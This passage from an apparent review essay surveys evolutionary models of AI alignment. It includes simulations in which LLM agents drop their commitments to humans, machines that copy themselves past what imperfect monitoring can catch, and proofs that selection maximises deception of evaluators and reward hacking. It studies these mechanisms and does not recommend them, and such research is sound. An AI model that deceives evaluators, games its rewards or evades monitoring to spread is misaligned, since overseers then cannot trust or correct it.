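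The conditional constitution was less severe than the theoretical version because it gave farms no instruction to stop sharing. It also used the partner's commitment and the average amount shared as signals, since real agents probably wouldn't know the exact mix of types.

| Average over ten runs | Sharers | Enforcers | Norm enforcers | Conditional enforcers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of beer given to humans | 13.9% | 21.6% | 26.7% | 33.0% |
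| Beer given to humans | 2,371 | 3,412 | 3,472 | 4,334 |
| Beer produced | 17,016 | 15,787 | 13,034 | 13,162 |
| Successful trades | 99% | 92% | 76% | 77% |

Norm enforcers gave away a larger share of their beer than ordinary enforcers did, but humans received almost the same amount from both because norm enforcers refused many more trades. Conditional enforcers produced about as much beer as norm enforcers and gave humans 25% more. The evidence for the 25% difference is moderate, with a p-value of about 0.05.

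None of the four populations kept its original commitment. If the sharers had followed their first principle throughout, humans would have received at least 8,500 units from them instead of 2,371. In the first three populations, the share given to humans had fallen to about 6% by the last 20 rounds. The share also fell among conditional enforcers, but it was always higher than in the other two enforcing populations.

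The change was usually gradual. Many constitutions still mentioned humans late in the simulation, but their commitments had weakened, become conditional, or been replaced by notes about seeds. Because each constitution was limited to ten principles, useful information competed with moral commitments for space. An operator could remove this particular pressure by storing the two separately.

Chassang repeated the experiment with a smaller open model, Qwen3-8B, again running each kind ten times. The shares given to humans were 16.9%, 25.2%, 27.1% and 34.4%, in the same order as before, and alignment again declined. In single runs with gpt-5-mini, conditional enforcers also came first and sharers last, although in one version ordinary enforcers did better than norm enforcers. The benefit of conditional enforcement therefore appeared with three models, but it is less certain that the self-referring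 rule helps.

Other experiments suggest that results will vary. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) explains that the norms that emerge in populations of language models depend on the model's existing tendencies, the wording of its prompts and how faithfully agents retain what they have agreed, as well as on the copying of successful behaviour.

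Who writes the rules may also matter. *Internal vs. External* (2026) compared constitutions that agents agreed on through discussion with constitutions evolved by an outside process. Under one evolved rule, agents had to spend a token to punish anyone who contributed too little. Agents that deliberated were reluctant to penalise their own members. One group required everyone to contribute at least 1% of their wealth and assumed this would be enforced automatically, but nothing in the simulation enforced it. If aligned agents behave the same way, designers may have to supply the rules about refusal.

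### Can the theory explain the decline?

The theory of rare mutation correctly suggested that conditional enforcement would do better, but it cannot explain why alignment declined so soon. The simulation replaced 40 of its 100 farms per round, so it covered about 40 generations. Under rare mutation, a closed-trade population of 100 with s = 0.5 would stay aligned for many billions of generations.

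That calculation is valid only when N²μ is small, and mutation was far too common for that. With 100 farms and a 2.5% chance per round of losing a given principle to rewriting, N²μ is 250. Dividing by 40 to allow for the faster turnover of farms still leaves about 6. The population would then be mixed most of the time, rather than staying in one pure state until an unlikely takeover.

The equation for steady mutation is a better guide. The table applies it to conditional enforcers with the thresholds above and compares them with unconditional enforcers that give away half their output. The population is very large, a fraction μ of the enforcers' copies turn selfish, and none turn back. Human receipts are the average amount humans receive per agent, including selfish agents and failed trades.

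| Copies that turn selfish, μ | Unconditional: lasting share | Unconditional: human receipts | Conditional: lasting share | Conditional: human receipts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 97.9% | 0.48 | 97.9% | 0.48 |
| 5% | 94.3% | 0.44 | 94.4% | 0.42 |
| 8% | 89.6% | 0.40 | 90.7% | 0.23 |
| 10% | 83.3% | 0.35 | 88.1% | 0.12 |
| 11% | none | 0 | 86.8% | 0.07 |
| 15% | none | 0 | 80.0% | 0 |

Conditional enforcers can keep a majority until μ reaches 17.2%, compared with 10.1% for unconditional ones, partly because they share less. When μ is between about 12.4% and 17.2%, most agents remain conditional enforcers, so someone who counted agents with the right principles would find a large aligned majority. But humans receive nothing, because the population never reaches the 85% at which sharing begins.

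Without shocks, humans receive the same from both kinds of enforcer when μ is below about 4.5%, because conditional enforcers then stay above 95% of the population and share fully. When μ is between about 4.5% and 10%, humans receive more from unconditional enforcers. Conditional enforcers, however, can recover from larger shocks. At μ = 8%, they recover from any shock that leaves them above 55% of the population, while unconditional enforcers need to stay above 74%. A designer would have to know how often copying fails and how large the occasional shocks are before choosing between them.

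Heavy mutation, estimated at 6% to 17% per copy, was probably only one cause of the decline in the simulation. Constantly rewriting every list may also have weakened commitments, even without any difference in growth. Assigning new farms at random, as Pilgrim and colleagues did in one condition, would show how much of the decline came from rewriting alone. Repeating the experiment with much rarer rewriting would test the theory of the long run more directly.

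### When agents can see each other's preferences

Enforcement in the farming game depends on agents seeing a partner's principles before they trade. Economists have studied this situation since Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced the *indirect evolutionary approach* in 1992. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) explains that in this approach, preferences determine behaviour, behaviour determines fitness, and fitness determines which preferences spread.

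A preference that seems to hurt an agent can benefit it if others can see the preference. Suppose one agent proposes how to divide ten units with another, and neither gets anything if the second agent refuses. An agent that accepts any offer might get one unit, while one that visibly prefers nothing to an unfair share will get five without ever having to refuse. If the proposer cannot see this preference, it makes both kinds of agent the same low offer, and the one that refuses ends up with less.

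Being observable therefore lets an agent commit to a course of action, and purely selfish preferences need not win. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* found that when agents choose their partners, selfish preferences can fail because selfish agents get stuck in arrangements that are bad for all of them. Preferences for the most efficient outcome can fail too. *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (2018) found that agents who care only about their own fitness may have no advantage when others can almost always see their preferences.

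In these results, "efficient" refers to the agents' own fitness. An aligned population is inefficient by that measure, so the results are less encouraging for alignment than they first appear. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) found that only efficient outcomes can be stable in its model, even when some types can deceive others. Mutants with a secret handshake can destabilize an inefficient population if the incumbents cannot see the signal or gain nothing from seeing it. This result does not apply to Chassang's norm enforcers, because they can see any weakening of the rules and refuse to trade with the agent responsible.

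Some AI developers already publish documents that resemble the farms' constitutions. Lawfare reports that two of these, Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec, play a part in training. A trading partner could read either document, but Chassang doubts that the partner could easily check whether an agent applies its constitution to every decision, especially if checking would reveal a company's trade secrets. He suggests that agents could judge partners by their past choices instead. Some imitators would still go undetected, so protection would depend on how often aligned agents recognised them.

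### Agents that need no partner

Even perfect detection would not help if selfish agents could do without trade. Chassang accepts that the approach fails if production becomes concentrated in large, integrated systems. A selfish farm that could grow both barley and hops would lose nothing if aligned farms refused to trade with it, so the closed-trade game would become the open-trade game again.

A selfish agent can spread despite this refusal even if it is only partly self-sufficient. Suppose an agent without a partner can still produce a fraction h of its normal output. A rare selfish agent among aligned ones then has fitness h, while the aligned agents, which give away a fraction s of their output, have fitness 1 − s. Refusal removes the selfish agent only if h is less than 1 − s. If aligned agents give away half their output, a selfish agent will spread if it can produce more than half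 its normal output alone. If they give away a tenth, it has to produce more than nine tenths.

Chassang notes that a market with only a few suppliers of language models could still have many agents that depend on each other, because agents built on the same model can have different principles and do different work. The effect of refusing to trade depends on what fraction of its output one agent, or one group of agents under common control, could still produce without the rest. That fraction could rise as models become more capable, and refusal would then protect alignment only if agents gave less to humans.

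## Human support as a source of selection

An agent that needs no trading partner may still need electricity, hardware and repairs. As long as humans supply these, their decisions about what to buy, power and repair affect which types of agent spread. In one recent model, markets fail to hold back machines that copy themselves slightly too much. In another, agents that help humans can spread because humans restore them after failures.

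### Machines that build machines

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy where machines use electricity to make either consumption goods for people or new machines. Machines wear out each period, so some output has to replace them. A machine's software determines how many new machines it builds before it starts making consumption goods, and each new machine runs a copy of that software. People cannot rewrite the software, but they own the electricity, and profit-seeking firms decide how much each machine gets.

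For illustration, suppose that K machines sharing the whole electricity supply produce 4K/(1 + K) units of output.

| | Efficient economy | Machines-only economy |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 1 | 3 |
| Total output | 2 | 3 |
| Output used to replace machines | 1 | 3 |
| Consumption | 1 | 0 |

In the efficient economy, each machine builds one replacement and uses the rest of its electricity for consumption goods. A self-promoting machine with the same electricity might build 1.2 replacements first and then produce 20% fewer consumption goods.

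If buyers cannot tell the two types apart, both sell at the same price and get the same amount of electricity, so the self-promoting type spreads. Ely and Szentes prove that the machines-only economy is then the only stable equilibrium. In the example, each of the three machines gets just enough electricity to build one replacement. People consume nothing, even though total output is 50% higher than in the efficient economy.

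An equilibrium is stable in this sense if a few machines with altered software, too few to affect prices, do not outgrow the others. The definition allows ties, so it is closer to neutral stability than to an ESS. In the machines-only economy, for example, a machine programmed to build exactly one copy ties with the others, although it has no electricity left for consumption goods.

Prices can solve the problem if buyers know exactly what each machine's software does. If nobody would pay for a machine that builds more than one copy of itself, a firm that ran the 1.2-copy machine in the example would spend 1 on electricity, sell 0.8 units of consumption goods and own 1.2 worthless machines. The firm would do better to leave the machine switched off, so the type would disappear. Transparency alone is not enough, because if buyers knew the difference and still paid the same price for every type,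 firms would be as willing to run self-promoting machines as any others.

In practice, buyers would know something about a machine but not everything, so Ely and Szentes let them see how many machines the seller's machine built, plus a random error. Suppose the error is never more than 0.1 either way, and its likelihood falls steadily to zero at that limit. An efficient machine, which builds one machine, then always appears to have built between 0.9 and 1.1. A machine that built 1.01 appears to have built more than 1.1 only 0.5% of the time. Even if people destroyed all its copies whenever this happened, it would leave about 1.005 copies on average and outgrow the efficient type.

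Halving the excess halves the machine's advantage but cuts its chance of detection to a quarter. A small enough excess therefore benefits the machine no matter how accurate the signal is, so the machines-only economy is again the only stable one.

The proof works only if the largest errors are very rare. Ely and Szentes ensure this by assuming that the error has a continuous probability density. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would detect the 1.01-copy machine 5% of the time. The machine would then leave only 0.96 copies on average, and destroying detected machines would keep the economy efficient.

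Better monitoring also slows the invasion when it cannot prevent it. In the example with rare large errors, the ratio of the 1.01-copy type to the efficient type takes about 930 generations to grow a hundredfold. If errors never exceed 0.01, the same growth takes about 92,000 generations even for the fastest-growing mutant. The efficient economy is unstable in both cases, but in the second it might last long enough for any practical purpose.

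Chassang points out that humans keep control throughout this model, whereas they have none in the farming game. Their control of the electricity doesn't save them, because each firm considers only its own profit and gains nothing by switching off a machine whose copies will sell at the normal price.

### Alignment as insurance

Human support can favour alignment if it depends on how an agent has behaved. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao study lineages of agents that share model weights and infrastructure, so a single failure can hit every agent in a lineage at once. Humans then help restore some of them. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which might last three months to a year.

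Suppose a shared failure happens in 5% of generations. In a normal generation, a selfish agent leaves two copies, and an aligned agent leaves 1.8 because it gives up a tenth of its resources (s = 0.1). After a failure, humans restore every aligned agent but no selfish ones, and each restored agent leaves one copy. A lineage's type is the fraction f of its agents that act as aligned agents in each generation.

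| Aligned fraction, f | Growth factor, normal | Growth factor, failure | Average factor | Long-run growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 1.90 | dies out |
| 10% | 1.98 | 0.10 | 1.89 | 0.534 |
| 25% | 1.95 | 0.25 | 1.87 | 0.565 |
| 50% | 1.90 | 0.50 | 1.83 | 0.575 |
| 75% | 1.85 | 0.75 | 1.80 | 0.570 |
| 100% | 1.80 | 1.00 | 1.76 | 0.558 |

The wholly selfish lineage has the highest average growth factor but dies out at the first failure. Growth factors multiply across generations, so a lineage's long-run size depends on the average of their logarithms, shown in the last column. Having more agents does not spread the risk, because a failure hits them all at once. If failures struck agents separately, a large lineage would grow by its average factor in every generation, and the wholly selfish lineage would outgrow the others.

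The best fraction maximises 0.05 log f + 0.95 log[2(1 − 0.1f)]. Setting the derivative to zero gives f = 0.05/0.1, or one half. With perfect targeting and no other support, the best fraction is the probability of a failure divided by s, capped at 100%. Lo and Zhao simulated the six lineages in the table over 200 generations. Runs of failures temporarily favoured the most aligned lineages, but the half-aligned one became the most common.

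### Imperfect targeting

Humans may restore the wrong agents. Let τ be the accuracy of their targeting, between one half and one, so that they support an aligned agent with probability τ and a selfish one with probability 1 − τ. After a failure, an agent leaves W copies without help and H more with it. In a normal generation, a selfish agent leaves m copies and an aligned agent leaves m(1 − s), while human support adds a reward of mB copies. If p is the probability of a failure and d = 2τ − 1, the long-run growth rate of a lineage is

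p log[W + (1 − τ)H + fdH] + (1 − p) log{m[1 + (1 − τ)B + f(dB − s)]}.

Lo and Zhao's first theorem gives the fraction f that maximises this rate:

1. If τ = ½, it is zero. Aligned and selfish agents get the same support, and only the aligned ones give anything up. Even if their work leaves humans better able to repair agents, all lineages share that benefit.
2. If τ is above ½ and dB is at least s, it is 100%, because the targeted reward covers what an aligned agent gives up. With s = 0.1 and 90% accuracy, the reward must be worth at least 12.5% of a selfish agent's normal copies.
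3. In all other cases, it is

p[1 + (1 − τ)B]/(s − dB) − (1 − p)(1 − τ)/d − (1 − p)(W/H)/d,

or the nearest limit if this is below zero or above one.

The first term is the value of alignment as insurance. The second is a deduction for help that reaches selfish agents, and the third is a deduction for the agents' ability to restore themselves. The table shows the result without rewards, with p = 0.05 and s = 0.1.

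| Targeting accuracy, τ | Aligned fraction if agents cannot restore themselves | Aligned fraction if W is a tenth of H |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50.0% | 40.5% |
| 95% | 44.7% | 34.2% |
| 90% | 38.1% | 26.3% |
| 80% | 18.3% | 2.5% |
| 70% | 0 | 0 |

Selection does not favour any alignment if accuracy is below about 74%, even when agents depend entirely on humans for restoration. If failures happen in 2% of generations instead of 5%, this minimum rises to about 86%, because agents need restoration less often and so gain less from human support.

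Rewards and insurance reinforce each other. With perfect targeting, a reward of B = 0.05 covers only half of what an aligned agent gives up, but it makes the first term 0.05/(0.1 − 0.05) = 1, so selection favours full alignment. A modest reward in normal times can therefore double the alignment that restoration alone would support.

The mixed result holds only if agents in the same lineage act independently, although agents that share weights might well behave alike. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao suppose that all agents in a lineage act alike in each generation. The lineage can then no longer spread its risk, and its best choice is either full alignment or none. With p = 0.05 and s = 0.1, alignment requires at least 88% accuracy if agents cannot restore themselves. With perfect targeting, alignment disappears once W exceeds 16% of H, compared with 53% when agents act independently.

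### How the support can fail

A lineage can also protect itself against failures by investing in its own backup systems. With perfect targeting, s = 0.1 and H = 1, each unit of output given to humans restores ten copies after a failure, so selection favours backups if a unit invested in them restores more than ten. When p = 0.05, the most successful lineage gives 5% of its output to humans if backups restore slightly fewer than ten copies per unit. If they restore more than ten, it puts that 5% into backups and gives humans nothing.

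Alignment can also disappear without any improvement in the agents' technology. Suppose humans can restore only a fixed total number of copies, so the help per agent falls as the population grows. If each agent can leave 0.05 copies without help, alignment disappears once help falls below about 0.095 copies per agent.

This loss is permanent if the population can keep growing without human help, which requires p log W + (1 − p) log m to be positive. If this sum is negative, the population cannot grow without limit, and alignment may disappear and then return when failures leave fewer agents to share the help. Agents that cannot restore themselves have W = 0, and for them dilution does not change the favoured fraction.

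Humans may also stop targeting their help. Checking how agents have behaved takes effort, while the benefits of alignment may go to everyone. Lo and Zhao model this with two inherited human types, one that targets its help and one that supports agents at random. If both types benefit equally from aligned agents, targeting is a *public good*, something people can enjoy without contributing. The targeting type then always grows more slowly than the other, so targeting disappears, and alignment disappears with it. Humans who target are in the same position as aligned agents in the open-trade game, because they give something up and gain no advantage over those who don't.

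The outcome is less certain if people who target keep some of the benefit for themselves. With p = 0.05, s = 0.1 and W = 0, selection among agents favours no alignment until 49% of humans target, even if they never make a mistake. If 80% target, it favours 38% alignment. More targeting therefore produces more alignment, which makes targeting more worthwhile. As in the closed-trade game, targeting takes over if it starts above a threshold and disappears if it starts below. In Friedman's game of buyers and sellers, honesty instead made inspection less worthwhile, so both rose and fell in cycles.

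The divide also falls as AI's effect on human growth increases, because people then gain more from alignment and fewer of them need to target for targeting to spread. Targeting that starts below the divide can survive if AI's influence grows fast enough to lower the divide before too many people stop targeting.

This part of the model assumes that targeting is a trait that spreads through human reproduction. Between 25 and 120 generations of agents pass in one human generation, and societies usually provide public goods through taxes or laws without waiting for selection to produce them. Lo and Zhao accept that institutions and collective decisions could change the result.

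### How much alignment humans need

The alignment that selection favours may be too little for humans to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity raises the human growth rate, that selfish activity lowers it, and that both effects increase with the number of agents per human. If the effects can increase without limit, humans need an aligned fraction of at least

harm/(benefit + harm),

where both are measured per unit of activity. When benefit and harm are equal, this is 50%. If the effects have an upper limit, humans need somewhat less, because their own growth can offset some of the harm.

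In the table above, selection favours 26.3% alignment when targeting is 90% accurate and W is a tenth of H. If humans need 50% alignment to survive, they gradually die out even though more than a quarter of agents' actions still help them. This assumes the agents could outgrow humans without human help, as they could if H = 1 and a selfish agent leaves two copies in a normal generation.

Because the real values are unknown, Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of values from wide ranges. Without rewards or self-restoration, selection favoured some alignment in 7.9% of them and enough for humans in 2.4%. With a reward of B = 0.2, the second figure rose to 36.4%. These percentages depend on the chosen ranges and do not estimate the chance of human survival. The probability of a shared failure is especially uncertain, since there is no record of failures that destroy every agent humans don't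 restore. Still, the comparison suggests that rewards in normal times could do much more for alignment than repairs alone.

Agents' dependence on humans can protect humans even when the aligned fraction is lower than humans need. Suppose agents cannot restore themselves, and humans can restore fewer of them as the human population shrinks. If the agents' selfish activity reduces the human population, each failure destroys more of the agents. Fewer agents do less harm, so humans can recover. Lo and Zhao prove that the human population cannot shrink to zero in this case, provided AI's effect on human growth is limited, though it may still fluctuate widely. In one simulation, selection favoured 20% alignment when humans needed 32%, and the human and agent populations both declined and recovered.

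Even limited self-restoration can reverse this feedback. As human help declines, the agents' own capacity W becomes larger relative to H, so selection favours less alignment and humans decline further. Growth in the human population has the opposite effect, so chance can determine whether humans prosper or decline. In 52% of 1,000 simulations with the same parameters and starting populations, alignment reached the level humans needed within ten human generations. Frequent early failures helped humans by holding back the agents while human restoration capacity grew. Lo and Zhao compare two runs, one in which humans prospered after five failures in the first human generation and another in which they declined after only one failure in that generation.

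### Comparing the two models

Ely and Szentes's theorems identify the equilibria that a few altered machines can upset, but they don't follow the economy from one equilibrium to another. Lo and Zhao derive their formula for the aligned fraction by comparing growth rates. While human support stays the same, a lineage's growth does not depend on how common it is. There is therefore no invasion barrier, and the fastest-growing type eventually outnumbers the others from any starting share. The half-aligned result describes a single type of lineage that mixes aligned and selfish behaviour, rather than a balance between aligned and selfish lineages.

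The models also differ in what a mutant can do. In Ely and Szentes's economy, a machine can exceed the efficient number of copies by any amount, and the smallest excesses are the hardest to detect. Lo and Zhao allow an agent only two actions, and humans distinguish them with the same accuracy however much the aligned one gives. If an agent could give 9.9% of its output instead of 10%, humans might rarely notice, and contributions could shrink in small steps. Targeted support would then need to depend on how much an agent gave, not just whether it gave anything.

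Ely and Szentes leave out shared failures, so their machines have nothing to insure against. They also keep the software simple, so a machine cannot adjust how it divides its output in response to prices or the amount of electricity it gets. They expect more flexible software to give mutants more ways to invade. They acknowledge that human control of the electricity is a favourable assumption. A machine that could secure its own power would be harder to contain.

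Lo and Zhao list further limits of their model. It specifies how AI affects human growth without deriving this from production or consumption, and its agents cannot anticipate selection or influence the people who judge them. They treat their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. The insurance formula also depends on the length of a generation, because p and s are measured per cycle.

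When Lo and Zhao study how the human and agent populations change together, they generally assume that agents reach the favoured fraction immediately. This assumption could be badly wrong. In three sets of simulations that began with highly aligned populations, agents typically took 600 to 2,200 agent generations, or 12 to 45 human generations, to come close to that fraction. In every set, at least 87% of their actions were aligned on average over the first human generation. In one of these sets, selection was moving the agents towards 20%, well below the third that humans needed.

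## Human evaluation and agents that design their successors

When people decide which agents to copy, they can reward alignment only as far as they can recognise it. Suppose evaluators give every agent that seems aligned extra resources worth B copies, and detect a selfish imitator with probability q. With open trade, an aligned agent's fitness is then 1 − s + B, and an imitator's is 1 + (1 − q)B. Selection favours alignment if qB is greater than s. With s = 0.1 and B = 0.2, evaluators have to detect more than half of the imitators. If they detect fewer, selection favours agents that only appear aligned, and evaluators will judge most of the resulting population to be aligned.

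### A judge with a favourite

A common way to train language models is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. A person compares pairs of answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer the person preferred. If both answers are accurate, the comparison rewards something else, such as brevity or an authoritative tone. Mattsson (2025), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on AI Alignment*, asks what happens when preferences for qualities other than accuracy are strong.

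In Mattsson's game, two models each give an aligned or a misaligned answer, and each model's payoff is the probability that the judge picks its answer. If only one answer is aligned, the judge picks it with probability 1 − ε, where ε is the judge's error rate. The first number in each cell is model 1's payoff.

| | Model 2 aligned | Model 2 misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 aligned | a, 1 − a | 1 − ε, ε |
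| Model 1 misaligned | ε, 1 − ε | c, 1 − c |

Each model has its own population of answers, which follows the replicator equation. If a and c are both between ε and 1 − ε, an aligned answer does better whatever the other model does, so both populations become fully aligned.

A strong enough bias reverses this. Suppose the judge makes mistakes 10% of the time but likes model 2's style so much that model 1 wins only 5% of comparisons between two aligned answers. Model 1 then does better with misaligned answers, which win 10% of the time by mistake. Mattsson concludes that when a and c are both below ε, model 1 becomes misaligned, model 2 stays aligned, and this outcome is stable.

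That conclusion does not quite follow from the payoffs. If c is also 5%, then once model 1 is misaligned, model 2 wins 90% of comparisons if its own answer is aligned and 95% if it is misaligned. Model 2 therefore becomes misaligned too. Model 1 then does better by returning to alignment, and the populations cycle as the buyers and sellers did in Friedman's game. Over the cycle, model 1 is aligned about 6% of the time and model 2 about 94%. Mattsson's outcome is stable if a is below ε and c is above it, which means that the judge's bias against model 1 is weaker when both answers are misaligned.

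The result also depends on the judge making mistakes equally often in favour of each model. A judge with a strong preference for model 2 would presumably rarely pick a misaligned answer from model 1 by mistake. If the judge made such mistakes less than 5% of the time in the example, model 1 would again do better by being aligned.

### Beliefs that pass the test

Bias is one reason why a high rating may not indicate alignment. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, studies imperfect tests in general. Each model in the simulated population holds a fixed number of "beliefs", and each belief has a score on an alignment test and a true value to the world. A model's chance of being copied is proportional to e^(βF), where F is the average test score of its beliefs and β is the strength of selection. True value has no effect on copying. A belief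 with a positive score and a negative true value counts as deceptive, although nothing in the simulation intends to deceive.

In the simplest version, scores and values follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ. The expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start is then

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/(2π),

which is 25% for ρ = 0, 17% for ρ = 0.5, 10% for ρ = 0.8 and zero for ρ = 1. Eicher varied ρ from 0 to 1, with 50 runs for each setting. When ρ was 0, the average deceptive share rose to 35% and the average true value stayed close to zero. When ρ was 1, no deceptive beliefs remained. Eicher reports these average shares and does not count the runs in which deceptive beliefs took over, but notes that the outcome still varied between runs at ρ = 0.8.

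Final test scores were almost the same at every correlation, between 0.39 and 0.43, so an evaluator who saw only the scores could not have told a population full of deceptive beliefs from one with none. Stronger selection made the population settle sooner but hardly affected the final deceptive share, which stayed between 19% and 21%.

A demanding test removes most of the deception if beliefs are normally distributed and their scores correlate well with their value. When ρ = 0.8, only 0.4% of beliefs that score two standard deviations above average have negative value, compared with 12% when ρ = 0.5. Rejecting only the beliefs with negative scores removes half of all beliefs, but none of those count as deceptive, so when ρ = 0.8 the deceptive share of the remaining beliefs rises from 10% to 20%.

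It cannot do so if deceptive beliefs score as well as the best ones. Eicher's next version draws beliefs from a benign, a neutral and a deceptive cluster, and gives the benign and deceptive clusters the same average score. When a tenth of the initial beliefs came from the deceptive cluster, 32% of the final beliefs were deceptive. Comparing these two figures somewhat exaggerates the increase, because some neutral beliefs have a positive score and a slightly negative value, so they also count as deceptive from the start. When half of the initial beliefs came from the deceptive cluster, 55% of the final beliefs were deceptive.

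Eicher then added mutation, which replaces some of a copy's beliefs with random ones. Under the strongest selection, the average score rose from 0.70 without mutation to 0.96 with it. With mutation, true value was slightly lower under strong selection (−0.083) than under weak selection (−0.058).

The last simulations changed the test as the population evolved. Aiming new questions at common deceptive beliefs lowered true value by 0.06 and left scores about the same. Gradually raising the correlation between score and value cut the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but lowered the average score by 0.10. A developer who judged tests by the models' scores would have rejected this improvement. Combining both changes with mutation worked best, raising true value by 0.12 and cutting the deceptive share by 8.7 points, with no significant change in scores.

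Eicher attributes this to synergy between the measures, but did not test them in pairs. Since targeted questions did harm on their own, a better correlation and mutation might have worked as well without them. Eicher's conclusion also lists higher test scores as a benefit of the combination, but the results do not show this. None of the simulations includes models that notice a test and change their answers, so they probably understate how hard it is to test capable agents.

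### A tree of programs

Mutation in Eicher's simulations is random. An agent that writes its successor's program can change all of it in one generation, and the changes need not be random. Harris represents this process as an infinite tree. Each point on the tree is a program, with branches to the programs it might design, each with some probability. Humans control a program's fitness by deciding how much computing power to give its successors, but they do not control what it designs.

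No program appears twice in the tree. Harris justifies this by the number of possible programs, which has 2.4 trillion digits for one terabyte of memory. In mutation–selection balance, mutation keeps recreating the types that selection removes. That cannot happen here because every generation consists entirely of new programs. For the same reason, there is no fixed list of types whose shares of the population could stabilize.

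Fitness does not have to rise either. If each program designs exactly one possible successor, the tree is a single line and there are no alternatives to select between. Fitness could then fall towards zero. Even an intelligent designer might allow this because, as Harris points out, a temporary loss of fitness might be a necessary step towards a much better design.

### Lineage exponents

A program's own fitness is therefore a poor guide to whether its descendants will last. Harris measures their prospects by the *lineage exponent*. Start with one unit of program n and let Zₙ(t) be the total amount of its descendants after t generations. The lineage exponent is

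gₙ = limit of Zₙ(t)^(1/t) as t grows,

which is the long-run geometric mean of the lineage's average fitness. If that average alternates between 1 and 4, the exponent is 2. In some trees the geometric mean never settles, and Harris then works with its highest and lowest long-run values.

Suppose program A has fitness 3 but all its descendants have fitness 1.5, while program B has fitness 1 and all its descendants have fitness 2. After one generation, A's lineage is three times as large as B's. B's lineage overtakes A's in the fifth generation and is about 80 times as large after twenty. In general, if one lineage has a higher exponent than the rest of the population, its share tends to 100%.

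Exponents can only stay the same or fall along a line of descent, because all of a program's descendants also belong to its ancestors' lineages. Harris illustrates this with a tree in which the first program has fitness 1 and every program has two equally likely successors, one fitter and one less fit. The difference is 1/2 in the first generation, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on.

| Steps from the first program | Fitness | Lineage exponent |
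|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 |
| Up | 1.5 | 2 |
| Down | 0.5 | 1 |
| Up, up | 1.75 | 2 |
| Up, down | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Down, up | 0.75 | 1 |
| Down, down | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Each exponent is the fitness that the program's best line of descendants approaches. Half of all successors are worse than their parents, but this does not lower the exponent, because later steps are too small to matter. After ten steps up, every later descendant has a fitness above 1.998, whichever way the remaining steps go. A single step down permanently lowers the maximum fitness its lineage can reach. Descendants of the first "up" program make up 50% of the population in the first generation, 75% in the second, 90% in the third and 96% in the fourth. In the long run, every program off the all-up line loses its share of the population.

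Lines of programs that stay aligned die out if they design successors only as well as selfish lines do and give away a fraction s of their output in every generation. Giving away that output multiplies their exponent by 1 − s. An aligned line that gives away a tenth could still win if its designs eventually became more than 11% more productive than those of its selfish rivals, perhaps because humans helped with them. A small early lead would not be enough, because only the long-run rate matters.

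### When fitness reaches its maximum

Harris finds that, under two conditions, mean fitness approaches the highest level that programs in the tree can reach or come arbitrarily close to, and almost all programs end up near that level. The conditions are that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some fixed chance η of producing a *locked copy* of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and only ever produces further locked copies.

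To see why, suppose the highest level is 2 and η is 10%, and divide the population at a fitness of 1.9. Unlocked programs above 1.9 put at least a tenth of their offspring into locked lines above 1.9, so the unlocked group above 1.9 grows by a factor of at most 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 per generation. Programs below 1.9 grow by a factor of at most 1.9. Locked lines above 1.9 grow faster than both groups and take over. The same argument works for any dividing line closer to 2.

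Harris also considers a weaker condition, in which every program has a chance of at least η of designing a successor as fit as itself. This guarantees only that the long-run geometric mean is at least η times the maximum, or 0.2 in the example, and mean fitness may fluctuate forever. If fitness has no upper limit, even locking is not enough, because a new program can be so fit that its offspring outnumber all the existing locked lines, even though most of those offspring have a fitness of zero.

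Locking preserves whatever a program does, aligned or not. In the Price equation's terms, locking prevents losses from copying but not from selection. Harris proves that if the average benefit to humans is bounded and varies continuously with fitness, it approaches the average benefit of programs at maximum fitness. In the open-trade game the fittest program gives nothing, so by this theorem what humans receive falls to zero.

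The outcome can be worse if the harm one program can do has no limit. Suppose the share of dangerous programs falls from 1% to 0.1% while the harm each can do rises from 100 to 10,000 units. Average harm per program then rises from 1 to 10 units, even though a larger share of programs is close to maximum fitness. In Harris's extreme example, a program with zero fitness does infinite harm, so any positive share of such programs makes expected utility infinitely negative.

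The share of dangerous programs can also fall while their number grows. If the population doubles each generation and the share of dangerous programs falls by a tenth, their number grows by 80% per generation. Where one such program would be enough to cause a catastrophe, people need to know how many there are.

### Deception that adds to fitness

Harris applies the locking theorem to evaluation by splitting each program into its real capability and its strategy for deceiving evaluators. Fitness is the sum of what each part contributes, and each part changes independently when a program designs its successor. Under the theorem, total fitness approaches its maximum, which requires both contributions to approach theirs. Selection therefore maximises deception as well as capability.

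Suppose capability adds up to 10 units of fitness and deception adds up to 2. An honest program with the best capability has a fitness of 10, and an equally capable deceptive one has 12. If one program in a thousand is deceptive at first and all programs are locked, deceptive programs become the majority after 38 generations. A smaller reward for deception delays this but does not prevent it. If deception adds only 0.1, it takes about 700 generations.

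The result depends on deception always adding to fitness. If evaluators refused to copy any program they caught deceiving them, a deceptive program's fitness would be 12(1 − q), where q is the chance of catching it. Honest programs would win once q exceeded one in six. If deception added only 0.1 to fitness, a 1% chance of catching it would be enough, although, as with Ely and Szentes's machines, the smallest excesses can be the hardest to detect.

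### Objective criteria

As another remedy, Harris proposes copying programs according to their performance on a well-defined computational task, with no human judgement. Programs would then gain nothing by deceiving evaluators. He accepts that they could still gain from *reward hacking*, getting a high score in a way that the task's designers did not intend.

This concession matters because Harris's proof also applies to reward hacking. If the second part of each program is its skill at exploiting the scoring system, selection maximises both this skill and capability, as long as the skill adds to fitness and changes independently of capability. Selection under objective criteria therefore still rewards cheating, but of a different kind. That could still be an improvement, since the ability to exploit one benchmark may be less dangerous than a general ability to manipulate people.

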